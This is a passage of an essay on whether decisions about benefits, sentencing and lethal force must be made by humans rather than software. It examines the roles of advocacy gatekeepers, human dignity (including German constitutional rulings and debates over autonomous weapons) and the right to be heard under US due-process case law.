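It also matters who can see a breach of the human-authority norm. A woman who receives a refusal letter usually can't tell whether an official considered her claim or simply approved the software's output, and without an appeal or an audit she can't easily tell whether the refusal was accurate. Institutions can help. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when states build a norm into international rules and organisations, they clarify what counts as a violation and how to respond to one. Their example is the inspections and sanctions that states coordinated against Iraq after the Gulf War. Few governments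 could have established for themselves what weapons Iraq had.

### Who already enforces the host

Legal recognition of a right doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Clifford Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues*, observes that many rights in human rights treaties have received few resources and little attention. Codification still helps, because people with a grievance can cite the right and try to revive it, but they usually need the support of gatekeepers such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. These gatekeepers long neglected the Dalits, or "Untouchables", who by Bob's count number about 160 million in India alone.

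The campaign against autonomous weapons shows how much a gatekeeper can matter. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter recounts that a small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been raising the issue since 2004 but other advocates had virtually ignored it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 attended a conference in London the following April. The small group had already been making its case for eight years, so a new argument probably doesn't explain the growth in support.

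How gatekeepers choose is harder to establish. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues held focus groups with people working on human security. Participants mentioned the qualities of the campaigners, the qualities of the adopting organisation and the wider political context. When they judged specific proposals, however, they much more consistently mentioned the nature of the issue and relations within the network of organisations. This suggests that advocates of human decisions should ask whether a host already has an organisation behind it and how that organisation gets on with the others. Participants' explanations of their choices may, however, leave out less respectable motives.

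An issue can also be neglected when it spans several advocacy networks. Carpenter's earlier study, *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), examines the stigma against children born of wartime rape, to which advocates had paid little attention. It concludes that whether advocates adopt an issue depends on dynamics across networks more than within any one of them. A general norm on automated decisions could plausibly be neglected in the same way, since these decisions concern privacy lawyers, welfare charities and arms control groups, each of which might leave the norm to someone else.

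Enforcement isn't strictly necessary. Women's suffrage spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had a regional body for women's issues from 1928, as in regions with no such body. An enforcer can also change the norm it takes on. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. If an audit office became the main enforcer of the norm of human authority, it would probably measure error rates and processing times, which would bring back the expiring argument.

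Bob complains that scholars overlook the groups that organise against new rights and that cite norms of their own, such as property rights. An advocate should therefore expect software suppliers and taxpayers' groups to claim the same host norm if the reason behind it allows them to.

### When the tests conflict

Few hosts are likely to pass every test, partly because some of the tests conflict. Widely accepted norms tend to be less clear. Franck says that the parties to the 1958 convention covered over their differences with a formula and left its content for later. Agreement was presumably easier because the formula settled so little. A principle such as human dignity may be popular partly because it is similarly vague, since governments can all endorse it while disagreeing about what it forbids.

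Clarity can also conflict with durability. The breaches that are easiest to demonstrate are often countable, such as wrongful refusals or weeks of delay, but engineers can work to reduce them. A reason that doesn't depend on performance will usually be harder to measure, and the official who has to apply it may find it abstract.

No drafting or campaigning can repair a host whose own reason leads people to prefer the machine, so the tests about that reason should come first. Advocates can repair some other weaknesses. For example, negotiators replaced the vague definition of the continental shelf with a precise one, and the opponents of autonomous weapons found their gatekeeper after eight years. A popular, clear and well-enforced host that fails the tests about its own reason could do the norm more harm than having no host, because the public would learn from it to judge decisions by a standard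 that machines may come to meet better than officials do.

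## Does human dignity require that a human decide?

Dignity looks like a promising basis for requiring a human to decide, because it doesn't depend on humans being more accurate. Someone who finds it degrading for software to settle whether a person lives or dies can still object when the software makes fewer errors. Dignity is also better established in law than almost any other principle. But its supporters need to show why a person's worth requires that another person decide her case, and they often leave this out.

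### Dignity in law and in recent texts on AI

Governments reaffirmed their faith in "the dignity and worth of the human person" in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Three years later, in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they described recognition of everyone's inherent dignity as the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, begins with the words "Human dignity is inviolable" and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Parliament cannot remove that principle by amending the constitution. A German claimant can therefore take a complaint about dignity to a judge, while the preamble to the Charter gives nobody an enforceable claim.

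Rules for AI now refer to human dignity. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which most European states belong, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Article 7, "Human dignity and individual autonomy", is one of the principles that apply throughout the life of an AI system (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024). It requires states to have measures to respect both, but it does not require that a human decide anything. The explanatory report could not add that requirement, because the Council of Europe (2024) says it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

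In *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI, the Vatican (2025) treats dignity as a criterion for judging a technology before anyone uses it, and concludes that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". The reason given is mostly that doctors answer for their patients' well-being, so they must use their own skill and judgement. The note presents dignity as something doctors must respect while deciding, so the rule relies at least as much on responsibility as on dignity.

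Pope Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to the subject. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on industrial labour, according to the Vatican notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo writes that human beings always transcend "their data profiles and any possible technical simulation", as quoted in the US Catholic bishops' conference article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Secular critics similarly object that software reduces people to data.

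### The object formula and the hijacked aircraft

German judges apply Article 1 using the "object formula", under which the state violates a person's dignity when it treats that person as a mere object. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig formulated the test in the 1950s, drawing on Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means.

The word "mere" matters. A tax office treats everyone as an object in some sense, because it collects their money whatever they think. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court conceded in a 1970 ruling on telephone surveillance that people are often objects of the law in this way. The court therefore asks in each case whether the treatment calls into question someone's standing as a conscious subject or as a person with legal rights.

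Their best-known use of the test concerned a law that Germany passed after the attacks of September 11. It allowed the defence minister or a deputy to order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). One ground was that the federal parliament had no competence to pass such a law, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The other was that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate those people's right to life and dignity.

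The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew are already at the hijackers' mercy and can do nothing to escape the state's decision either. The state then kills them as a means of saving people on the ground. The judges went through the arguments for doing so and rejected each of them:

- To the argument that passengers accept the risk when they board, they replied that this was an "entirely preposterous fiction".
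- To the argument that the passengers will die within minutes anyway, they replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. People on the ground could rarely be sure of the facts in any case.
- To the argument that the passengers have become part of the weapon, they replied that this treats them as things.
- To the argument that the state must protect the people on the ground, they replied that it may do so only by constitutional means.

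The court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, said the protection of dignity permits no infringement, as DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) reports. So the number of people the air force could save made no difference.

The judges came to the opposite conclusion for a plane carrying only hijackers. They reasoned that holding attackers to the consequences of their free choices treats them as subjects, and that they can still save themselves by turning away or landing. On this view, the state can kill someone without violating his dignity as long as his own conduct led to the killing and he can still prevent it.

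The ruling is awkward for the human-authority norm because the judges condemned a human decision. A minister who gave the order after long deliberation would have violated the passengers' dignity as much as a computer that gave it instantly. However, the ruling offers a reason that would still hold if technology improved. Uncertainty troubled the judges, but even if a system identified hijacked planes perfectly, shooting them down would still use the passengers as a means.

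### From dignity to a human decision

An advocate of the norm therefore has to show that there is something objectifying about a machine's decision as such. One way to argue this concerns data:

1. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
2. Software decides a case from recorded features, such as a diagnosis or a payment history, and treats everyone with the same features alike.
3. To settle someone's fate in this way is to treat her as a mere object, because nothing about her counts except the data.
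4. So software must not settle her fate, and a human must.

The German court gave some support to the third step in 1969, when it held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality. This idea later influenced data protection law. But the court upheld the household survey at issue, so collecting some personal data was not enough to violate dignity.

The third step seems too strong. A law that pays everyone a pension at 67 considers one recorded fact about a person and ignores the rest, and most people would call that equal treatment. The argument is also likely to weaken, at least in part, as programs become more capable. It applies to a program that computes a score from a dozen entries on a form, but much less to one that reads the claimant's letters and asks her what a bad day is like, especially if the alternative is an official with ten minutes to spend on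 her file.

The other argument concerns recognition:

1. Respect for dignity requires anyone who takes a grave decision about a person to recognise her as a person, which means grasping what the decision will do to her life and giving that weight.
2. Only someone who understands what a human life is worth can recognise her in this way.
3. Software does not understand this, however accurate its decisions are.
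4. So if software alone decides, nobody recognises her in deciding.
5. So a human must take grave decisions about people.

The Vatican defends something like the middle steps when it denies that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy. It says that empathy involves recognising another person's uniqueness and grasping what even their silences mean, and that a machine can only simulate this, so more accurate software does not weaken the argument.

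The argument has two weak points. One is the claim that respect always requires recognition by the decision-maker. The other is the fourth step, since the people who approved the software knew that it would refuse some claimants and may have thought hard about what refusal would do to them. If that is enough recognition, the institutional reading of the norm satisfies dignity. To require a human in every case, the advocate must hold that this particular woman needs recognition from someone who has her case in front of them.

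### Killing

The argument from recognition is most persuasive when the decision is to kill. Christof Heyns, a lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed autonomous weapons even if they could obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do. According to Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Heyns argued that the target becomes an object to destroy and has no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns also thought that the people in whose name the weapon kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the opportunity to make a moral decision.

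The philosopher Peter Asaro relies more on law. He argues that the laws of war presuppose human combatants, because somebody has to interpret them. Under Red Cross guidelines, for example, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only if her actions cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly and are meant to support one side against the other. Software may one day apply such guidelines well, so this part of his argument could stop holding. But Asaro also argues that justice includes a human duty to weigh the evidence and deliberate, and he would ban autonomous weapons even if they met every legal requirement.

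A report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, which Sharkey also discusses, distinguishes the attacker's duty to kill only after considered human judgement from the target's right to some chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity. The right has a narrower reach than campaigners usually want, because much of modern warfare already denies it. A bomber crew several miles up cannot see anyone plead, and neither can soldiers firing artillery over a hill.

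Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, presses this objection in a personal post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She argues that if dignity comes from our capacity to govern ourselves, any weapon that harms people against their will violates it, and she sees no reason why autonomous weapons should be worse. She also considers an account by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for whom dignity is a high rank that modern societies have extended from the nobility to everyone. On that account, being killed by a lower sort of being might be an insult, but so would being killed by a bacterium, which she finds absurd. She advises people in the weapons debate to avoid the word "dignity" until they agree on what it means.

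The bacterium is a poor comparison because, outside germ warfare, nobody sends it. Kahn (2022) gives a better one in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. A university has to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building. Sending in a robot seems no worse than sending in workers, and possibly much better, but many people would balk at using the same method on human beings because it expresses contempt for them. This explains the intuition quite well, but it means the wrong lies in the attitude of the people who send the machine. A commander might send it because she expects it to kill fewer civilians, and it would be strange to call that contempt.

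Kahn develops this possibility through a series of imagined cases. An officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position, and the only available soldiers would probably attack civilians. She also has autonomous weapons that would reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks that respect for dignity permits her to use them. If capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians, he thinks respect for dignity requires her to. In the last case, a disciplined company of soldiers is also available, but the machines are still more accurate. Kahn concludes that, unless other considerations intervene, the officer must choose the machines.

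The German judges refused to sacrifice the passengers for a larger number of people on the ground, so one might object that dignity does not allow such calculations. That objection holds only if a machine that kills an enemy soldier violates his dignity. If it doesn't, the officer who uses the machine isn't sacrificing anyone's dignity. Kahn's cases and the objection both depend on whether death by machine is a wrong in itself, which the argument from recognition was supposed to establish.

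Dieter Birnbacher, the philosopher who has criticised these arguments in most detail, ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity, because living under weapons they can neither predict nor understand may cause a dread comparable to the mental pain of torture. But remote-controlled missiles and drones could cause the same dread, so in his view the wrong lies in the suffering, regardless of whether a human or a machine selects the target.

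Sharkey takes a middle position. She thinks autonomous weapons do offend against dignity, as do other weapons that cause extreme suffering, and that dignity works best alongside other arguments. The objection she finds most convincing is that robots can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. She sees no good reason to expect that machines will ever acquire the moral understanding such judgements need, even though the objection sounds like one that better technology could answer.

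Dignity gives the clearest reason for a human decision when a human could respond to the target, as when a police officer faces a man with a knife. The German ruling supports this, because its treatment of the hijackers depended on their ability to change the outcome by changing their conduct. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender takes that chance away from its target. If engineers gave it that ability, part of the objection would no longer apply. The remaining objection would be that mercy must be possible even for someone who does not surrender.

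### A refused loan and the cases in between

Suppose a bank's software rejects a man's application for a car loan in a second, after comparing his income, debts and missed payments with those of earlier borrowers. Few people would say that the bank had violated his dignity, though every step of the argument from data seems to apply. Lenders were scoring applicants long before anyone worried about AI. The man needs the bank to apply its terms fairly, and he can try another bank. The bank hasn't used him to save someone else, and its refusal implies little about him as a person.

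Heyns would probably have disagreed with this conclusion, because he thought machine decisions violated dignity in non-lethal matters too and regarded weapons as the test case for AI in general. But if an automatic refusal of a parking permit violates dignity, the word loses most of the force it has when someone's life is at stake. Birnbacher similarly criticizes people who equate dignity with the whole of morality, so that every wrong violates it.

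One possible place to draw the line is at the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death sentence automatic for first-degree murder. The justices behind the lead opinion objected that the law treated those convicted as a faceless mass, and held that respect for humanity required a court to consider each offender's character and circumstances. They considered individual sentencing in lesser cases good policy, but not a constitutional requirement. The case involved no machine, but their objection was much the same as the one about data points.

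The German judges' reasons suggest that the line could extend to other decisions. They were troubled that the passengers were helpless, could not escape the decision and served as a means to someone else's safety. Decisions to lock someone up or take away her child share some of these features. The state overrides the person's will in something central to her life, and she cannot go elsewhere. It also judges her, for instance as a danger or an unfit mother, and people may reasonably want to hear that judgement from someone who understands what it means.

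The disability claim is harder because the claimant depends on the state and has no other agency to try. In 2010 the German court held that Article 1, together with the constitution's commitment to a social state, gives people a right to the minimum they need to live. Birnbacher's list includes support in situations of severe need. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires a threshold level of certain capabilities, such as control over one's environment. But on all these accounts dignity entitles the claimant to the money. If software pays eligible people more reliably than officials do, her dignity gives her a reason to want the software.

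The dignity argument therefore starts to fail well before the case of the refused loan, roughly where officials stop judging or overriding a person and start checking whether she meets a condition. Many decisions involve both. Comparing a blood test with a threshold is a check, while deciding whether to believe a woman's account of her pain is closer to judging her. A norm that followed dignity closely might require a human to decide whether to believe her but not to read the blood test, even within a single claim.

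### Careless officials and claimants who prefer the machine

Even where dignity seems to call for recognition, human officials often fail to give it. A clerk with sixty files to clear before lunch may see only the data, and the minister in the hijacking case would have been treating people as objects even if he had given the decision his full attention. The usual reply is that a clerk could have done otherwise. The claimant can appeal to his sympathy, and if he ignores her, a person has wronged her. Software has no sympathy to appeal to.

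This reply is good as far as it goes, but it makes the norm more demanding. An official's capacity for sympathy can affect the result only if the official has time to use it and the power to depart from the rule. Dignity therefore supports the most expensive kind of human decision rather than token review, and the agencies most tempted to automate can't afford that kind.

Some claimants would rather not deal with an official. A woman whose claim concerns incontinence may prefer typing the details into a form to describing them to a stranger. Sharkey points out that concerns about dignity in healthcare often involve bodily functions. She also cites Nora Jacobson, who interviewed people marginalised by their health or social status, along with people who worked with them, and identified contempt from others as one injury to dignity. Someone who expects contempt from an official may well find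 the software more respectful.

It would be odd to override such a woman's choice for the sake of her dignity, particularly if dignity comes from autonomy. But Pop notes that autonomy for Kant was the capacity to act on universal moral principles, not simply freedom to choose. There is also precedent for overriding a person's choice on this ground. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on dwarf-throwing, a bar entertainment, although the performer wanted the work. The court treated dignity as something he could not waive.

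But the French judges were dealing with public degradation, which an online form hardly resembles. A more natural way to respect the woman would be to let her choose, by giving people a right to a human decision if they ask for one. The human-authority norm is stricter, because it requires agencies to have a human decide even when the claimant doesn't care.

### Does dignity mean the same thing everywhere?

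The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity was a useless concept in medical ethics because it added nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden reached a milder conclusion in a 2008 study of how courts use the word. He found that they broadly agree on a minimum core, which is that every human being has an intrinsic worth that others must respect. Beyond that core, judges in different countries interpret dignity differently. People on both sides of the arguments over abortion and euthanasia also appeal to dignity.

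This vagueness causes practical problems. When scientists threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its weapons research, its president promised that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey asks what else he had ruled out. He might have meant all military research, any use of AI to replace human control, or only weapons that break the laws of war.

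The object formula partly answers this, since it is narrower than the word "dignity" and judges have decided hard cases with it. Kahn adds that we can make progress with a concept nobody fully understands, and treats dignity as a high moral status that restricts what others may do. Both replies show that dignity has some content, but not that this content includes a rule about who decides. The core McCrudden identifies is about worth and respect, and a government could accept all of it while automating its benefits office.

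Different traditions agree on the core of human dignity. Heyns based one version of his case on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which he read as closely linking the rights to life and dignity. In the Cairo Declaration of 1990, member states of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference affirmed that all people are equal in basic human dignity, and grounded this equality in people's common descent from Adam and submission to God. But traditions still attach different values to the word. Sharkey cites the political scientist Doron Shultziner's point that an Islamic interpretation may involve a different view of the rights and social position of men and women from that of a Western liberal democracy.

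For decisions by machines, the important difference between the Vatican's account and Kant's is where dignity comes from. The Vatican traces human capacities to God and regards AI as a tool that can only imitate a person. On this view, no improvement in software could make AI fit to judge human beings. Kant, in the passage that Pop quotes, attributes dignity to "the human and of every rational nature". If a machine ever became rational in his sense, able to recognise moral principles and act on them, his account would give no reason to exclude it. A secular court will find Kant much easier to cite, because the Vatican's account depends on beliefs that many citizens don't share.

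### Dignity as a host

Human dignity appears in the founding texts of the United Nations and in many constitutions, and no government openly rejects it. But it requires a human decision only in some cases, mainly when the state kills a person, punishes her or overrides her will in something central to her life. In most administrative decisions, it requires a correct result and decent treatment.

The argument from dignity covers a narrower range of cases than the argument from accuracy, but it holds up better as machines improve. A flawless execution machine would still trouble anyone who thinks that a person should decide on a death. The argument from recognition would fail only if machines came to understand what a life is worth, which is much harder than making fewer mistakes. The argument from data is less durable, for the reasons already given.

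Breaches of a dignity requirement are hard to detect because an auditor can check whether an official opened a file and how long he spent on it, but not whether he recognised the claimant as a person. If agencies had to prove compliance, they would probably count signatures, so token reviews would pass.

Dignity has powerful defenders, including constitutional courts and Human Rights Watch, which has invoked it against autonomous weapons. German judges may apply it narrowly, however, because they cannot weigh a violation against savings or convenience. A ruling that automated refusals violate dignity would forbid them however much they saved, which gives judges a good reason to reserve the finding for extreme cases.

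Dignity thus supports the case-by-case reading for a small class of grave decisions. It might also support the institutional reading. The German judges described people as free by nature to determine their own being, and a population governed by rules that no human could change would have lost much of that freedom. But that loss would injure people collectively, and Birnbacher holds that only individuals have dignity. The philosopher Micha Werner doubts that talk of collective dignity is useful. The woman with the disability claim could not easily complain of the loss, because the rules might treat her very well as an individual.

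## Does the right to be heard require a human listener?

The woman whose disability claim the software refused would struggle to show that the refusal violated her dignity, but she has the simpler complaint that nobody listened to her. The right to be heard, which lawyers sum up in the maxim "hear the other side", appears in Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the United States it is the core of due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

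Until recently only humans could hear a case, so the judges who defined the right to be heard had no reason to say whether a machine could do it. Advocates of the human-authority norm can argue that those judges all assumed a human listener, while a benefits agency can argue that they left it free to use a machine. Which argument is stronger depends on the purpose of a hearing.

### Welfare payments in New York

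American judges went furthest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty people on welfare in New York City had sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. The city then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

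The justices held that this was not enough, mainly because the recipient never appeared before the official who decided. Before stopping the payments, the city had to give her:

- timely notice with detailed reasons
- a chance to present her case orally and to question hostile witnesses
- permission to bring a lawyer
- an impartial decision-maker, who had not taken part in the decision under review
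- a decision that rested only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind them.

Nothing on the list requires a human decision-maker, though everyone involved must have assumed there would be one. The justices gave practical reasons for an oral hearing. Most recipients couldn't write well enough to argue on paper and couldn't afford help. Someone who speaks can also adapt her argument to whatever seems to matter to the decision-maker, and where the dispute depends on whether she is telling the truth, they thought written statements "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision". Her caseworker couldn't speak for her, since he had usually collected the facts against her.

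The opinion mentions dignity as a reason for paying welfare, not for holding a hearing. The justices said that the hearing had "one function only", to protect the recipient from an erroneous termination of benefits. They also quoted the lower court's worry about "honest error or irritable misjudgment". Irritability is a human failing, so this argument for a hearing gives some support to using software.

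### What a hearing is worth

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court turned this concern with error into a general test. The claimant had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a health questionnaire. After reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the state agency wrote to him that it thought he had recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits ended that July. He could have a hearing before a judge within the Social Security Administration only after the payments stopped, and he would have waited more than a year for it.

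The justices decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing beforehand. They said courts should consider three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of any additional safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost. Disability decisions usually depended on medical reports, which doctors could present adequately in writing. Eldridge had also seen the agency's reasons before it decided and had a chance to answer them.

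An invented example shows how the test might work. Suppose an agency stops benefits for 100 people after a review on paper, and 5 of those decisions are wrong. Holding hearings first would reduce the errors to 3 and, at $200 per hearing, cost $20,000.

If a person who wrongly loses her benefits is $6,000 worse off, the hearings prevent $12,000 of loss. Each hearing is then worth $120, less than its $200 cost. If she is $20,000 worse off, the hearings prevent $40,000 of loss and each is worth $400, twice its cost. The hearings break even when the loss per person is $10,000.

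Now suppose the agency buys software that makes only 3 wrong decisions in 100 without any hearing. A human hearing that also leaves 3 wrong decisions in 100 adds nothing, however serious each mistake is. The hearing would be worth its cost only if it corrected some of the software's mistakes.

| What the hearing changes | Worth per case if a mistake costs $6,000 | Worth per case if a mistake costs $20,000 |
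|---|---|---|
| Officials' errors fall from 5% to 3% | $120 | $400 |
| The software alone errs in 3% of cases, and so does the hearing | $0 | $0 |
| The software's errors fall from 3% to 2% | $60 | $200 |

At the lower loss, even a hearing that corrected all the software's mistakes would be worth only $180. The argument from accuracy is therefore temporary here too, and the hearing stops being worthwhile well before the software becomes perfect.

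Courts don't do this arithmetic, and they rarely have the figures for it. In Eldridge's case, the parties cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure counted only people who had appealed after reconsideration, while the low one covered all terminations and left out mistakes that the agency corrected quickly. The justices thought that "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well. Claimants could add evidence at any stage, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal did not show that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

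The size of the loss is just as hard to settle. The majority reasoned that disabled workers were generally less desperate than people on welfare, since they might have savings or other income. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home and furniture, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Whether a hearing is worth its cost in the example depends on which description of the loss one accepts.

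The majority also noted that the cost of extra hearings "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited. Anyone who argues that an official should hear every claimant has to answer this point, which gets harder as the alternative gets cheaper.

### A hearing as something owed to the person

Many people would say a hearing can be worth the money even when it confirms a correct decision, which implies that accuracy is not its only purpose. Suppose a benefits agency correctly stops payments to two women. One spends half an hour explaining her circumstances to an official, who listens and tells her why the rules don't help her. The other receives a letter. It is natural to think that the agency treated the first woman better, though both lost their benefits.

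Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, complained in 1976 that the justices in *Mathews v. Eldridge* had treated accuracy as the sole purpose of procedure. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) quotes a later article in which Mashaw described a "need to explain and justify our actions" and argued that losing the chance to do so denies our self-worth. On this view, a hearing would still have value even if decisions were more accurate without one. To show that the listener must be human, an advocate also has to argue that explaining oneself to a machine doesn't satisfy this need.

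Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that taking part matters for its own sake. In American law, he finds the idea most clearly in the right of criminal defendants to represent themselves or choose their lawyer. Most defendants let a lawyer speak, so he concludes that the law protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement. This is a good point about who speaks, but it doesn't bear on who listens. The lawyer still addresses a judge or jury, and few defendants would see a change of listener as minor.

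Huq's objection about humiliation is harder to answer. He thinks an impersonal decision might often protect a claimant's dignity better than an encounter with a powerful stranger who may dislike her, and the woman who would rather type her symptoms into a form would agree. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener is partly habit, and that what seems insensitive today may seem ordinary to our children. If he is right, Mashaw's reason could stop applying too, because people's expectations would change even if machines didn't improve.

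Huq finds the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan's version hardest to dismiss. Allan argues that people who take part in a legal process exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and that the law's claim on their allegiance depends on this. Huq says he may not have a complete response, though he isn't persuaded that a state's legitimacy depends on involving each person in its decisions. Allan's argument supports a human listener more strongly than Mashaw's because it concerns a relationship among citizens and not just how the claimant feels. A citizen who answers a charge is asking others who live under the same law to accept her account, whereas software doesn't live under that law and has no allegiance to give.

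### Did the courts ask for a human?

Judges have started to apply these ideas to software. In the best-known American ruling, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence for which the judge had consulted a risk score from a program named COMPAS. According to Huq, the court held that due process does not allow such a score to be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. He reads this as a requirement to keep a human judge involved.

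The court gave Loomis less help in challenging the score itself. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the court recognised the program's opacity as a significant problem but upheld its use, and that Loomis could not verify his score. So he had a human judge and a right to speak, but he could say little about one important piece of evidence against him. A judge who can't examine a score either may be reluctant to depart from it, which would leave the human decision close to token review.

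Loomis would probably have gained more from access to the evidence than from a guarantee that a human would make the final decision. The welfare claimants in New York won the right to question witnesses as well as the right to a meeting. Their case was about benefits and his was about a criminal sentence, but the point about witnesses still applies, because a score is like testimony against the defendant that nobody can question.

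Stewart, an independent researcher, offers some evidence that access to information about how a system behaved matters. He collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions involving algorithms, in areas such as jobs, housing and benefits. Challengers succeeded in 1 of the 11 finished cases where they never got such evidence, and in 101 of 109 where they got at least some. Six of the other eight were claims against online platforms, which have legal immunity in the United States.

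Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it can't show that access causes success. His coding of doubtful cases is another problem. He counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. This made well-prepared cases, which tend to win anyway, more likely to count as cases with access. He also did all the coding himself.

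In one of his examples, a challenge succeeded without anyone demanding a human decision-maker. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55. The commission could show the filtering because it had data on how the software treated many applicants. The complaint was age discrimination, and software that ignored age would have resolved it as well as a human recruiter would.

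Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, by contrast, would keep a human referee but have software assess the evidence from the hearing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the software would analyse the transcript and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee would then review the recommendation and sign it. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

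At that speed, a referee could issue 36 rulings in the time one used to take. Five minutes may not be enough to read the transcript, so the software would do most of the work of considering what the claimant said at her hearing. Agreeing would take only a signature, but a referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. An agency could present such a system as a human decision after a hearing, and the paperwork would support that description.

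### A right to contest or a better machine

Legal scholars disagree about whether people need a way to challenge individual decisions or whether making the whole system more reliable is enough. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, note that American proposals mostly regulate AI systems in general and in advance. They argue for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Existing schemes already handle large numbers of disputes, such as those over credit card charges.

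Huq would focus on improving the machine, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He adds that scholars still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of such a system. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a supporting essay in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI.

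Huq argues that adding a human can make decisions worse, and calls the result "undue process". His main example is federal sentencing. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. He also cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk assessment and made the predictions less accurate.

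This evidence is about officials using their own discretion, not hearings. A probation officer who overrides a score on instinct adds his own judgement, whereas a claimant at a hearing can add facts that nobody else has. Huq himself discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

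He considers a cheaper design in which only people whom the software narrowly refuses can appeal to a human, and he remains sceptical even of that. Such a design could also shut out the people with the best reason to appeal, because a wrong record, such as somebody else's conviction, can make a person look clearly ineligible.

A well-calibrated system will still refuse some people wrongly, and its accuracy in other cases does little to help them. American doctrine partly supports Huq. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the risk of error in "the generality of cases" shapes procedural rules, not rare exceptions. But the Court also relied on the fact that Eldridge could answer the agency's reasons and would get a hearing later. A right to contest a decision helps people who are wrongly refused more than calibration does. It doesn't settle whether a human must answer the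 challenge, because these people most need an answer that can change the result.

Stewart proposes a way for people to start contesting a decision without involving an official. They could submit altered versions of their own details and see whether the outcome changes, without learning how the software works. A claimant who suspected that the system had misread her work history could correct it and run the claim again. She could then collect evidence for an appeal without a lawsuit.

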